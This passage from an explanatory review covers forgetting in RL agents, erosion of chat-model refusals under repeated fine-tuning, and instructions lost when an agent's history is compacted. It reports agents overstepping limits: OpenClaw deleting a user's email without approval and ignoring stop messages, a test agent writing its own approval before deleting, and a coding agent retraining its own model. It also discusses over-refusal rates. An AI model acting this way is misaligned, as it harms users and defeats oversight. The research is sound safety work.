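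They also tried training a DQN more often on its catastrophic states, without a separate danger model, and found no improvement. They attribute this to the agent's need to learn about the approach to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself. They don't report a comparison with a DQN given an equally large penalty for dying, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the separate memory and how much from the penalty.

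The Atari experiments counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and a penalty strength of 0.5. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three games, but its effect on safety varied:

- In Asteroids, the agent lost fewer lives as well as scoring higher.
- In Seaquest, it lost lives at about the same rate as the DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have traded safety for points.
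- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the DQN never scored within a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly.

Freeway gives the most dramatic result but is weak evidence about forgetting, because the DQN never learned the task. The penalty helped by giving the agent feedback before it had crossed the road. The toy tasks are better evidence that intrinsic fear prevents repeated catastrophes.

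### Learning fear from examples

With intrinsic fear, an agent has to experience a catastrophe before it can learn from it. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, instead gave an agent 38 short examples of approaching danger and 38 of safe movement, modelled on the way parents warn children. A memory network compared the agent's latest steps with the examples, and the agent received a penalty if those steps were similar enough to the dangerous ones.

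The test was a simulated walk along a pavement to a goal, in episodes of at most 150 steps. Stepping into the road ended the episode without a penalty, so an ordinary agent got no signal that the road was dangerous.

| Method | Average episode length | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear learned from single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear learned from sequences, low threshold | 129 | 0.001 |
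| Fear learned from sequences, middle threshold | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear learned from sequences, high threshold | 108 | 0.001 |

Agents with a low or middle threshold stayed alive longer than those with no fear, but they almost never reached the goal. For comparison, a method that started from a policy known to be optimal earned an average of 0.769. The examples taught the agents some avoidance without any experience of dying. But longer survival does not show that a fearful agent can also do useful work, since an agent can extend an episode by wandering in a safe place.

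Fear based on single images led the agent to walk into the road. It gave a small penalty almost everywhere, so the agent could reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early. A badly calibrated version of intrinsic fear could have the same effect. If F were 0.1 in every state, ten more steps would add as much penalty as dying once, ignoring discounting and any task reward.

### Which experiences a controller should keep

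A controller can lose a rarely used skill in the same way even when nothing dangerous is involved. In *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) trained a controller to swing a pendulum upright using a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the controller had to build up momentum, which it could do in either direction. After 100 episodes, it had learned both ways. It then began to use mostly one direction and explored less, so its buffer of the latest 50 episodes filled with swings in that direction. By episode 390, it could no longer swing the pendulum up the other way. The direction it mostly used later changed several times quickly, and by episode 507 it could no longer balance the pendulum at all.

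Keeping every sample, and replaying those with large prediction errors more often, largely prevented this. The same method did worse than the short buffer on another task, in which four electromagnets had to move a steel ball to a set position. Each magnet's effect changes sharply with the ball's position, so the controller must be very accurate in the places the ball actually goes, and learning about other places reduces that accuracy. De Bruin and colleagues conclude that no single rule for selecting experiences works on every task.

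An earlier study, *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2016), combined two buffers on a simpler version of the magnet task. One held the most recent samples. Once the other was full, each new sample replaced one from the most crowded part of the range of states and actions, so unusual samples lasted longer. Drawing a quarter of the training examples from the second buffer improved performance both from the usual starting point and from unfamiliar ones.

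They also tried deleting the samples with the smallest prediction errors, on the theory that the controller had least to learn from them. This did worse than deleting the oldest samples. Once the controller predicted a region well, its samples from that region had small errors and were soon deleted. If its predictions there later got worse, it had no samples left to relearn from. This rule is especially bad for dangers, because a safe agent should always predict them well and would therefore keep deleting its evidence about them.

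Preserving unusual samples is better for safety, but how unusual a sample is does not show how dangerous the situation was. Like the local-forgetting buffer, a rule based on crowding could delete the robot's few samples of a person in an otherwise familiar aisle. Crowding also takes a lot of computation to measure, so the 2018 study considered a simpler rule that keeps samples from moments when the controller was exploring most. That rule would miss an emergency that occurs while the robot is following its normal routine. The tasks in both studies also stayed the same throughout, so old samples were unlikely to become outdated.

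### Hospital warnings that erase their own evidence

Hospitals can create a similar loop with models that predict which patients are likely to die. If doctors act on a warning and save the patient, the medical record shows a patient with alarming test results who survived. A model retrained on such records learns to underestimate the risk those results indicate.

Suppose 40 percent of patients with a certain pattern of results would die without special treatment. Doctors act on 90 percent of the model's warnings, and the treatment prevents 90 percent of the deaths, so only 7.6 percent of these patients die. A retrained model could then rank them below patients with a 10 percent risk who never triggered a warning. If doctors relied on the new ranking, they might stop giving the treatment that had kept the death rate low.

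Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this process in 2023 with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations:

- A model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after one round of retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors that a model correctly leaves unflagged, so the retrained model raised more false alarms for the same share of deaths caught.
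- A new model for predicting deaths lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity if the hospital had already been using another model, which predicted kidney injury. Preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths.
- When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

In Adventure Seeker, a DQN forgets dangers because dangerous states vanish from its data. The hospital still sees patients with dangerous test results every day, but the link between those results and death has vanished because the records do not show which patients a warning helped. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that Vaid and colleagues therefore want hospitals to track everyone whose care a prediction influenced. Analysts could then try to separate patients who were never in great danger from those whom treatment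 saved. But if doctors follow nearly every warning, there will be few untreated patients to learn from.

Retraining can also help, as *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows for emergency patients from 2018 to 2023. The simulation measured how often a model ranked a patient who needed admission above one who did not. A model trained once, on data from 2016 and 2017, did so 87.5 percent of the time, and one retrained every six months did so 89.3 percent of the time. Retraining every three months brought no further gain. The original model got worse mainly between 2020 and 2022. These results probably differ from Vaid's because the predictions were tested on past records and could not change who was admitted, so the newer data reflected real changes in patients and hospitals rather than the model's own influence.

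Vaid's study is also a simulation, and hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how much good that will do. The wide range of losses reflects this uncertainty. The study supports checking for feedback before each retraining, but it does not predict how much a particular hospital's model will deteriorate.

### What it costs to protect a fear

Intrinsic fear needs a signal that a catastrophe has happened. In an Atari game, losing a life is an obvious signal. But a warehouse robot might damage goods that nobody inspects until the following week, and by then it may be hard to identify which states led to the damage.

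The danger buffer also starts empty, so the agent must experience at least one catastrophe of each kind before it can learn to avoid it. For a robot working among people, engineers would have to stage or simulate the accident, or supply examples as Sanchez and colleagues did. Simulated accidents protect the agent only as far as they resemble real ones. The fear radius is another limitation. If a person steps out from behind a shelf one second before a collision, the earlier states look like any other trip down the aisle, and including them in the danger buffer would train the robot to avoid every aisle.

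F can also keep predicting a danger that no longer exists. Suppose forklifts used to cross one aisle, and the warehouse then moved them elsewhere. The danger buffer never deletes anything, so F continues to train on the old near misses. If the robot avoids the aisle, it will not collect the data that would show the aisle is now safe.

Even if the robot goes back, F changes very slowly. Suppose the aisle accounts for 100 of the 1,000 states in the danger buffer and, after many safe trips, 1,000 of the 1 million in the safe buffer. Although about 91 percent of the stored states from this aisle are now safe, F is trained on equal numbers from both buffers, so the aisle makes up 10 percent of its danger examples and only 0.1 percent of its safe ones. If F's inputs do not distinguish the old states from the new, its best estimate of the danger is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001), or 99 percent. The robot would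 need about 111,000 safe states from the aisle to bring that estimate down to 50 percent.

The outdated fear also weakens the guarantee on lost reward. If the best route now spends 20 percent of its time in the aisle, ε is 0.2, and with c = 0.5 the possible loss rises to 0.1.

Deleting danger states after a fixed time would remove this outdated fear, but the robot would then go back to forgetting dangers and repeating catastrophes. Because the danger states are in a separate buffer, an engineer who knows that the forklifts have moved can delete the states from that aisle and keep the rest. The robot's own safe trips are weaker evidence that the danger is gone, since there would also be long runs of safe trips if the danger were still there but rare.

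## Refusal behaviour in language models that are fine-tuned again and again

Refusing dangerous requests is a rare but safety-relevant behaviour in a chat model. Developers train this behaviour before release, but later training may never include requests that the model should refuse. Suppose a hospital trains a chat model on medical questions, then on insurance rules, then on its own software. The new data contain thousands of requests that the model should answer and none that it should refuse, so if an update weakens the model's refusals, nothing in the data corrects them.

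Developers call this further training fine-tuning. They often do it with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave an original weight matrix W frozen and train two narrow matrices, B and A. The model then uses

W + BA.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. Freezing W does not protect refusals, because the model's answers depend on the sum of W and the adapter's update. Removing the adapter restores the original behaviour, but developers who train a model on several tasks may merge each adapter into W before training the next, so the changes accumulate.

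Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning can also happen without anyone ordering it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent with a routine maintenance task that retrained and replaced the model it shared with the application it was fixing. Such retraining also removed a learned refusal.

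Researchers measure the damage with the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. They also measure over-refusal, the percentage of harmless requests that it refuses, using requests that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Both measures are needed because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

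### Safety training as the earlier task

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety training as the first task in a sequence and a customer's data as the second. They gave a pretrained model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful prompts with refusals, and half were harmless prompts on similar subjects with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics, film reviews or programming, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with six methods from continual learning:

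- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety.
- Learning without Forgetting penalises changes to the model's last internal state, measured on the customer's own data.
- A-GEM stores safety examples and removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on them.
- Refresh Learning replays stored refusals and adds a short unlearning step before each update.
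- Dark experience replay stores the safe model's outputs on safety examples and trains the model to keep reproducing them.
- MagMax fine-tunes as usual, then merges the models from the two tasks by taking the larger change for each weight.

The table shows the attack success rate for each method, with the score on the new task in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
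|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 (24.8) | 6.2 (95.4) | 46.4 (20.7) |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 (23.8) | 1.6 (92.2) | 8.7 (8.5) |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 (20.4) | 2.1 (94.5) | 4.3 (18.9) |
| A-GEM | 0.9 (22.6) | 1.6 (95.4) | 0.4 (20.7) |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 (22.0) | 0.2 (87.3) | 0.0 (20.1) |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 (22.0) | 0.7 (94.4) | 0.5 (18.9) |
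| MagMax | 16.0 (22.8) | 2.2 (90.4) | 9.3 (14.6) |

The methods that stored safety examples kept the attack success rate below 2 percent on every task. The weight penalty left the rate at 44.8 percent after training on mathematics and more than halved the programming score. On these harmless data, A-GEM was about as safe as dark experience replay and slightly better at the new tasks.

Dark experience replay became the best-performing method when a tenth of the customer's examples were harmful, with attack success rates of 1.7 to 5.9 percent, compared with 6.8 to 16.6 percent for A-GEM. Learning without Forgetting also seemed to do well, at 2.1 to 4.3 percent, but its three rates are identical to those for clean data, which may be a copying error. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, its rate on mathematics rose to 55.6 percent, while dark experience replay's stayed at 3.5 percent.

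The way dark experience replay works suggests why it was more robust. For each stored example it keeps the logits, the raw scores that the safe model gives to every possible next token. It then minimises

L(w) = L_new(w) + c·‖f(x) − z‖²,

where L_new is the loss on the new task, f(x) is the model's current logits on a stored prompt, z is the stored logits and c is the penalty strength. The pull back towards the safe outputs grows with the drift, so it can repair damage. A-GEM only edits updates that conflict with the stored examples. Learning without Forgetting checks for drift only on the customer's data, where there may be no harmful requests or, worse, examples that teach the model to comply with them.

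The method needed few examples. Alssum and colleagues normally stored 250 for the mathematics task. When a tenth of the data was harmful, cutting this to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent.

Under the same conditions, models trained with dark experience replay refused 9 to 16 percent of harmless test requests, compared with about 1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues did not include the original safe model in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the method added unnecessary refusals or preserved existing ones. They also tested only one task after the safety training.

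### Stored refusals and stored outputs

Replay can train a model on the answer stored with an example, or train it to match an earlier model's outputs on that example. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the effects of these two methods over a sequence of tasks.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, two chat models that had already had safety training, on completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples per task. The replay buffer held 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers, and they mixed the same 500 examples into every task. They kept only harmful prompts that the original model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered.

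The training loss was

L = L_task + a·L_answers + b·L_outputs.

L_answers is the usual loss for predicting the stored answer, and L_outputs is the average squared difference between the current model's logits and the original model's. Setting a and b each to 0 or 1 gives four versions: no replay, stored answers only, stored outputs only (dark experience replay) and both.

Suppose the original model starts its reply to a harmful prompt with a refusal 80 percent of the time, and training on Python code lowers this to 50 percent. L_outputs and L_answers both raise the figure again. L_outputs stops raising it at 80 percent, where the model's outputs match the stored ones. L_answers keeps raising it towards 100 percent, because the stored answer is a refusal and the model still gives it only 80 percent probability. Training on stored outputs therefore restores the original refusal rate, while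 training on stored answers pushes the rate higher and can also increase refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The table shows results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. Attack success rate is measured on 240 harmful requests, and over-refusal on 500 deliberately difficult harmless ones.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
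|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Stored outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

On Mistral, training with stored answers cut the attack success rate by 51.1 percentage points from the original model's but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Stored outputs changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. The original Mistral answered 125 of the 240 harmful requests and refused 65 of the 500 harmless ones. After training with stored answers, it answered about two of the harmful requests and refused about 332 of the harmless ones.

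Whether retention is desirable depends on how the original model behaved. Mistral answers nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama refuses nearly three-quarters of the difficult harmless ones, and matching their outputs preserves these faults. Dark experience replay looked much safer in Alssum and colleagues' study partly because it copied a model that they had just trained to refuse.

Fine-tuning without replay also reduced Llama's over-refusal from 72.4 to 11.1 percent, even as the model lost its safeguard against harmful requests. A selective method would keep the refusals of harmful requests and remove only the unnecessary ones. None of the four versions did this, though some came closer than others on an easier set of harmless prompts. The original Llama refused 4.8 percent of these prompts, compared with 24.9 percent for the version with stored answers and 10.5 percent for the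 version with both signals. The attack success rate stayed near 1 percent in both replay versions.

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the buffer matters too. On Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried equal numbers of each, still 500 in total, with both signals and two task orders. In one order, over-refusal fell by 11 points and the attack success rate rose by 6 points. In the other, over-refusal fell by 15 points and the attack success rate rose by 1 point. Including more harmless prompts may be a simple way to reduce over-refusal, but two runs on one model are too few to find the best ratio.

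Scores on the three tasks barely differed between versions. Mistral's average score on Python code, for instance, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with or without replay. A company that checked only these scores would miss that one version answers 70 percent of harmful requests and another refuses two-thirds of difficult harmless ones.

Several checks support the main contrast. It appeared again with three random seeds in one task order, and in a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, a chat model from Google. The replay versions took slightly more training steps than the version without replay, but when the researchers equalised the steps and batching, the average results changed by at most 3.3 points. But other models judged all the answers, and no human checked their judgements for errors.

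### Why the order of the tasks matters

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran all six orders of the three tasks without replay and with both signals. The table gives the final attack success rates.

| Order | Mistral, no replay | Mistral, both signals | Llama, no replay | Llama, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 76.2% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| German, code, science | 74.6% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 1.2% |
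| Code, science, German | 73.8% | 6.2% | 33.8% | 0.8% |
| Science, code, German | 62.5% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Science, German, code | 57.9% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 2.1% |
| German, science, code | 67.1% | 8.3% | 24.6% | 0.8% |

Without replay, every training order raised the rate above the original model's, but the increase varied widely even though each model saw the same 15,000 examples. Both models did worst when the science questions came last.

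The damage a task does to refusals also depends on the tasks before it. When Llama learned the science questions first, its attack success rate rose by 4.6 points. When it learned them last, the rate rose by 12.9 points in one task order and 21.7 in the other. Earlier fine-tuning had apparently made its refusals easier to weaken. A developer who tested the science data on a fresh model would badly underestimate their effect at the end of a sequence of tasks.

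Damage can also partly reverse. In one task order, the attack success rate against Mistral fell from 72.9 percent after the first two tasks to 57.9 percent after training on code. The code contained no refusals to relearn from, so it is more likely that Mistral could still recognise harmful requests and that training on code undid some of what had been suppressing its refusals.

Repeated fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is all of one type. Fine-tuning on 5,000 code examples, split into three successive batches, raised the attack success rate by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

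### An internal signal that did not track safety

Testing refusal repeatedly takes time, so monitoring the refusal direction inside the model could be a convenient alternative. Researchers compute this direction as the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depended heavily on a single such direction in 13 open models. A model that keeps this direction therefore seems likely to keep its refusals.

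Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the direction before and after fine-tuning, using cosine similarity (1 means no change). These are the results for Mistral:

| Training | Similarity to original direction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs | 0.976 | 46.7% |
| Stored answers | 0.718 | 1.0% |
| No replay | 0.737 | 69.6% |

The direction turned about as far in the model that refused almost every harmful request as in the model that answered most of them. An alarm based on similarity to the original model would have flagged both, but not the model trained on stored outputs, which still answered 46.7 percent of harmful requests. The original Mistral was not very safe, so staying close to it does not make a model safe.

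On Llama, the direction also lost most of its effect on refusals. Suppressing it in the original model removed 69 percent of refusals, but after training with stored answers, suppressing the new version of the direction removed only 6 percent. The model evidently still refused through some other mechanism. The researchers examined one layer of each model, so a direction in another layer might explain the remaining refusals.

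### Leaving out the examples that change the model most

Replay requires a set of harmful prompts with good answers. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tried to protect refusals using only the new task's data. Their method selects examples from each batch as follows:

1. It computes the loss on every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the average.
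2. It computes the size of the gradient on each remaining example.
3. It trains on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median size, keeping a fifth of the original batch.

The idea is that large gradients come from examples whose desired answer is very unlike what the safety-trained model would say. Many are questions with one-word answers, whereas a chat model tends to give explanations. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 general instructions, its attack success rate rose from 2.1 percent to 18.4 percent with the largest-gradient examples, 12.7 percent with randomly chosen examples and 5.8 percent with medium-gradient examples.

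They then trained three models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over the training stages.

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

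Training on less data accounts for part of the benefit. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on a random fifth of the examples gave nearly half of the total reduction. Choosing which examples to use gave the rest, without clearly lowering the average task score. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, with attack success rates of 3.0 to 13.3 percent, but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Computing a gradient for each example increased the computation by 51 percent.

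The filter could be a poor choice for a model that has to replace outdated knowledge. In a linear model, the gradient on an example is proportional to the error, so the largest gradients tend to come from the examples that most contradict what the model has learned, which are also the ones that would correct an outdated mapping. Bach and colleagues taught their models new skills but did not test them on facts that had changed, so their scores would not measure this problem.

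### Steering updates away from safety

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, combine several of these ideas in a method for long sequences of tasks. Like directional forgetting in the tracking filter, SafeAnchor allows change in some directions and restricts it in others:

1. It uses 500 safety examples to measure Fisher information in each adapter layer. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, it considers combinations of weights as well as single weights. About eight directions per layer hold 90 percent of the information.
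2. While the model learns a new task, it removes most of each gradient's component along those directions. It is strictest in the layers that matter most for safety.
3. It adds a penalty if the model's outputs on the safety examples drift from what they were before the current task.
4. After each task, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5 percent of its original value, it runs 200 steps of replay.
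5. It measures the safety directions again and merges them with the old ones.

Guo and colleagues rated safety from 0 to 100 by averaging scores for refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and programming, then extended the sequence to finance and science.

| Method | Original model | After three tasks | After five tasks |
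|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 43.6 | 24.9 |
| 10 percent safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 64.8 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad, the best earlier method tested | 91.4 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

Most of SafeAnchor's benefit came from restricting the gradients. With that step alone, the score after three tasks was 82.4, and the output penalty and monitoring together added less than 3 points. When SafeAnchor never updated its safety directions, the score was 80.1, so the directions that matter for safety shift as the model learns. After three tasks, performance on the new tasks was within 1.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning.

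Task order made little difference here. Across all six orders of the first three tasks, SafeAnchor scored between 83.9 and 85.2 and ordinary fine-tuning between 40.5 and 44.9. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a much wider spread without replay, perhaps because their tasks differed more in format and language, or because averaging three safety measures masks large changes in refusal.

The comparison with replay is harder to accept, because a better-chosen set of replay examples might have removed much of SafeAnchor's lead. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a model trained with 10 percent safety examples mixed in lost 26.6 points after three tasks. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, the replay buffer made up about 9 percent of the training data, and after training on its stored answers, both models refused more harmful requests than they had at the start. The studies used different models,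 safety data and scores, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

None of SafeAnchor's eight main benchmarks measures over-refusal either. This is a serious gap, because a related method, SafeLoRA, can increase it. SafeLoRA also restricts changes to the weights, guided by the difference between a chat model and its pretrained version. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell from 38.3 to 20.3 percent, but over-refusal rose from 11.1 to 43.7 percent.

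### Is this ordinary catastrophic forgetting?

Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to catastrophic forgetting. The best argument for this is that remedies for forgetting also reduce the loss of refusals. Replaying a few hundred examples prevents most of the damage, and so does matching the model's old outputs, which gives it no new information. Interference is also plausible because the model processes harmful and harmless requests with many of the same weights.

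However, safety did not fade at roughly the same time as other earlier tasks in these experiments, as it should if it were just another earlier task. Without replay, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models lost at most 2.3 points on average on earlier fine-tuning tasks. But over the six orders, the attack success rate rose by an average of 16.6 points on Mistral and 27.7 on Llama. The mismatch was even sharper in Bach and colleagues' experiments. Under ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing on average on its earlier tasks, but its attack success rate averaged 44.2 percent. Qwen3-4B lost 18.5 points on earlier tasks, but its rate averaged only 16.6 percent.

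These figures are not strictly comparable. A task score can fall gradually, but a model either refuses or complies, so a small shift in probabilities can change many answers at once. Qi and colleagues later found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which would make refusals unusually easy to undo. Ordinary interference could therefore sharply reduce refusals while leaving more robust skills intact.

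Another explanation, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues argue for, is that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, since safety training is brief compared with pretraining. Consistent with this, Bach and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples with large gradients left models closer to their pretrained versions, and further from their safety-trained versions, than fine-tuning on examples with medium gradients. Li and Sreedhar's small models lost a grammar rule in a similar way, using a more common pronoun instead of following the rule.

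A model may also learn from harmless data to answer every request, since every example pairs a request with an answer. Llama's refusals of harmful and harmless requests fell together, which is consistent with this explanation. If so, the model has overgeneralised and may still be able to recognise danger. Mistral's partial recovery after training on code also suggests this.

In all three explanations, training on new data changes a response that the data never contradict, which is interference as defined at the start. The label "forgetting" is therefore reasonable, and it has led researchers to useful remedies. But it is misleading if it suggests that a model that retains other tasks well has also kept its refusals. The weak results for elastic weight consolidation do not settle whether the label fits, because that method often does badly against ordinary forgetting too.

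### Larger models and longer sequences

The models in these four studies have between 2 and 9 billion weights, far fewer than leading models, and none went through more than five tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado say they did not test larger models, reasoning models or longer sequences.

Older evidence suggests that size alone does not protect refusals. Qi and colleagues found the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, as well as in a small Llama model. Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that deliberate fine-tuning with adapters could undo the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. Ji and colleagues found that larger models had a stronger tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. These studies do not show how much of its refusal behaviour a large model loses over many rounds of harmless training, or whether replay would cause as much over-refusal.

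The number of rounds may matter as much as size. Guo and colleagues found that SafeAnchor slowed the loss to about 2 points per task but did not stop it. If that rate continued, a model fine-tuned every month would lose about 24 points in a year. The loss possibly continues because SafeAnchor's output penalty compares the model with its state just before the current task, so each small loss becomes part of the next reference. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always matched the original model's outputs, which should keep the reference from drifting, but they did so over only three tasks. A fixed reference would also preserve outdated refusals, such as those on a topic the developer has since decided to allow, until someone replaced the stored outputs.

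## Instructions lost when an agent's history is summarised

A language-model agent can lose an instruction without any change to its weights. Much of its information about the current job is text: the user's requests, its own replies, and the files or emails it has opened. The model takes this text as input at every step, but the text must fit in its context window. When the history of a long job nears that limit, the software that runs the agent has a model summarise it, then replaces the history with the summary, a process called context compaction.

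An agent's history poses the same retention problem as weights or a replay buffer, because new material competes with old for limited space. The history contains outdated material, such as an abandoned plan, and lasting facts, such as how a project is organised. It may also contain a rare safety-relevant instruction, such as a request to wait for approval before deleting anything. A good summary would omit only the outdated material.

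Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that histories of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average. Their summaries were about as long as those of histories a tenth the size, so each instruction in a long history competed with far more material for space. An instruction left out of the summary is lost at once, rather than gradually as with a decaying weight, unless the agent can find it elsewhere.

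### The OpenClaw incident

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had deleted email from her inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which summarises the agent's history, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

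Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old email in bulk while she tells it "Do not do that" and, a minute later, "Stop don't do anything". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes there. In replies collected in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she called it a "rookie mistake". She also said she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

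Later accounts differ on the damage. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central put the loss at hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. In early March, Fortune (2026) quoted a speaker at the Mobile World Congress who called Yue "Meta's head of AI safety" and repeated that she had lost everything.

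Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports commentators' view that an agent is almost certain to forget a rule that exists only in the chat, whereas text in OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction. This fits Yue's account, but the screenshot does not show the summary, so it cannot confirm what the summary left out. Losing the original instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored messages only minutes old. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command for a plain "stop", and her first messages were worded differently, which may be why the agent ignored them.

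### Unapproved deletions in a test inbox

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Compaction took place at 100,000 tokens and used the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. They then told the agent to continue, but did not approve any deletions. They tried five wordings of this message with each of 20 summaries, making 100 sessions.

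The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. The sessions came from only 20 summaries, so the 30 percent figure is less precise than it would be from 100 independent trials.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Preserving an instruction through compaction is therefore necessary, but the agent may still disobey it.

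The main experiment tested 15 standing instructions, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". Wang and colleagues added each one to the start of 50 long histories of three kinds: tool use, online research and chat. Another model judged whether each summary still contained the instruction. The table shows the percentage retained. The histories for GPT-5.4-mini were 220,000 tokens long, and those for the other models were 100,000 tokens long.

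| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's summary prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's summary prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's summary prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's summary prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| Separate extractor | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

The average across all the compaction methods was 17 percent. Two of the methods do not write summaries and kept almost nothing. Without them, the average is about 23 percent.

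OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, yet many summaries left them out. Retention in the chat histories rose when Anthropic's prompt included an explicit request to preserve every standing instruction, but only to 25 percent with gpt-oss-120b and 38 percent with another open model. The chat results may be unusually low because each history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably drop an instruction from the first conversation as no longer applicable. However, the research histories were single continuous jobs at 100,000 tokens, and the open models retained less than a fifth of the instructions there too.

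The extractor in the last row is a small language model that reads each user message as it arrives. If it finds a standing instruction, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, and the software attaches this list to every later summary. The agent's model chose the action that followed the instruction in 93 to 96 percent of test questions with the list attached, and in about 54 percent with the summary alone.

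### Company policies that disappear from the summary

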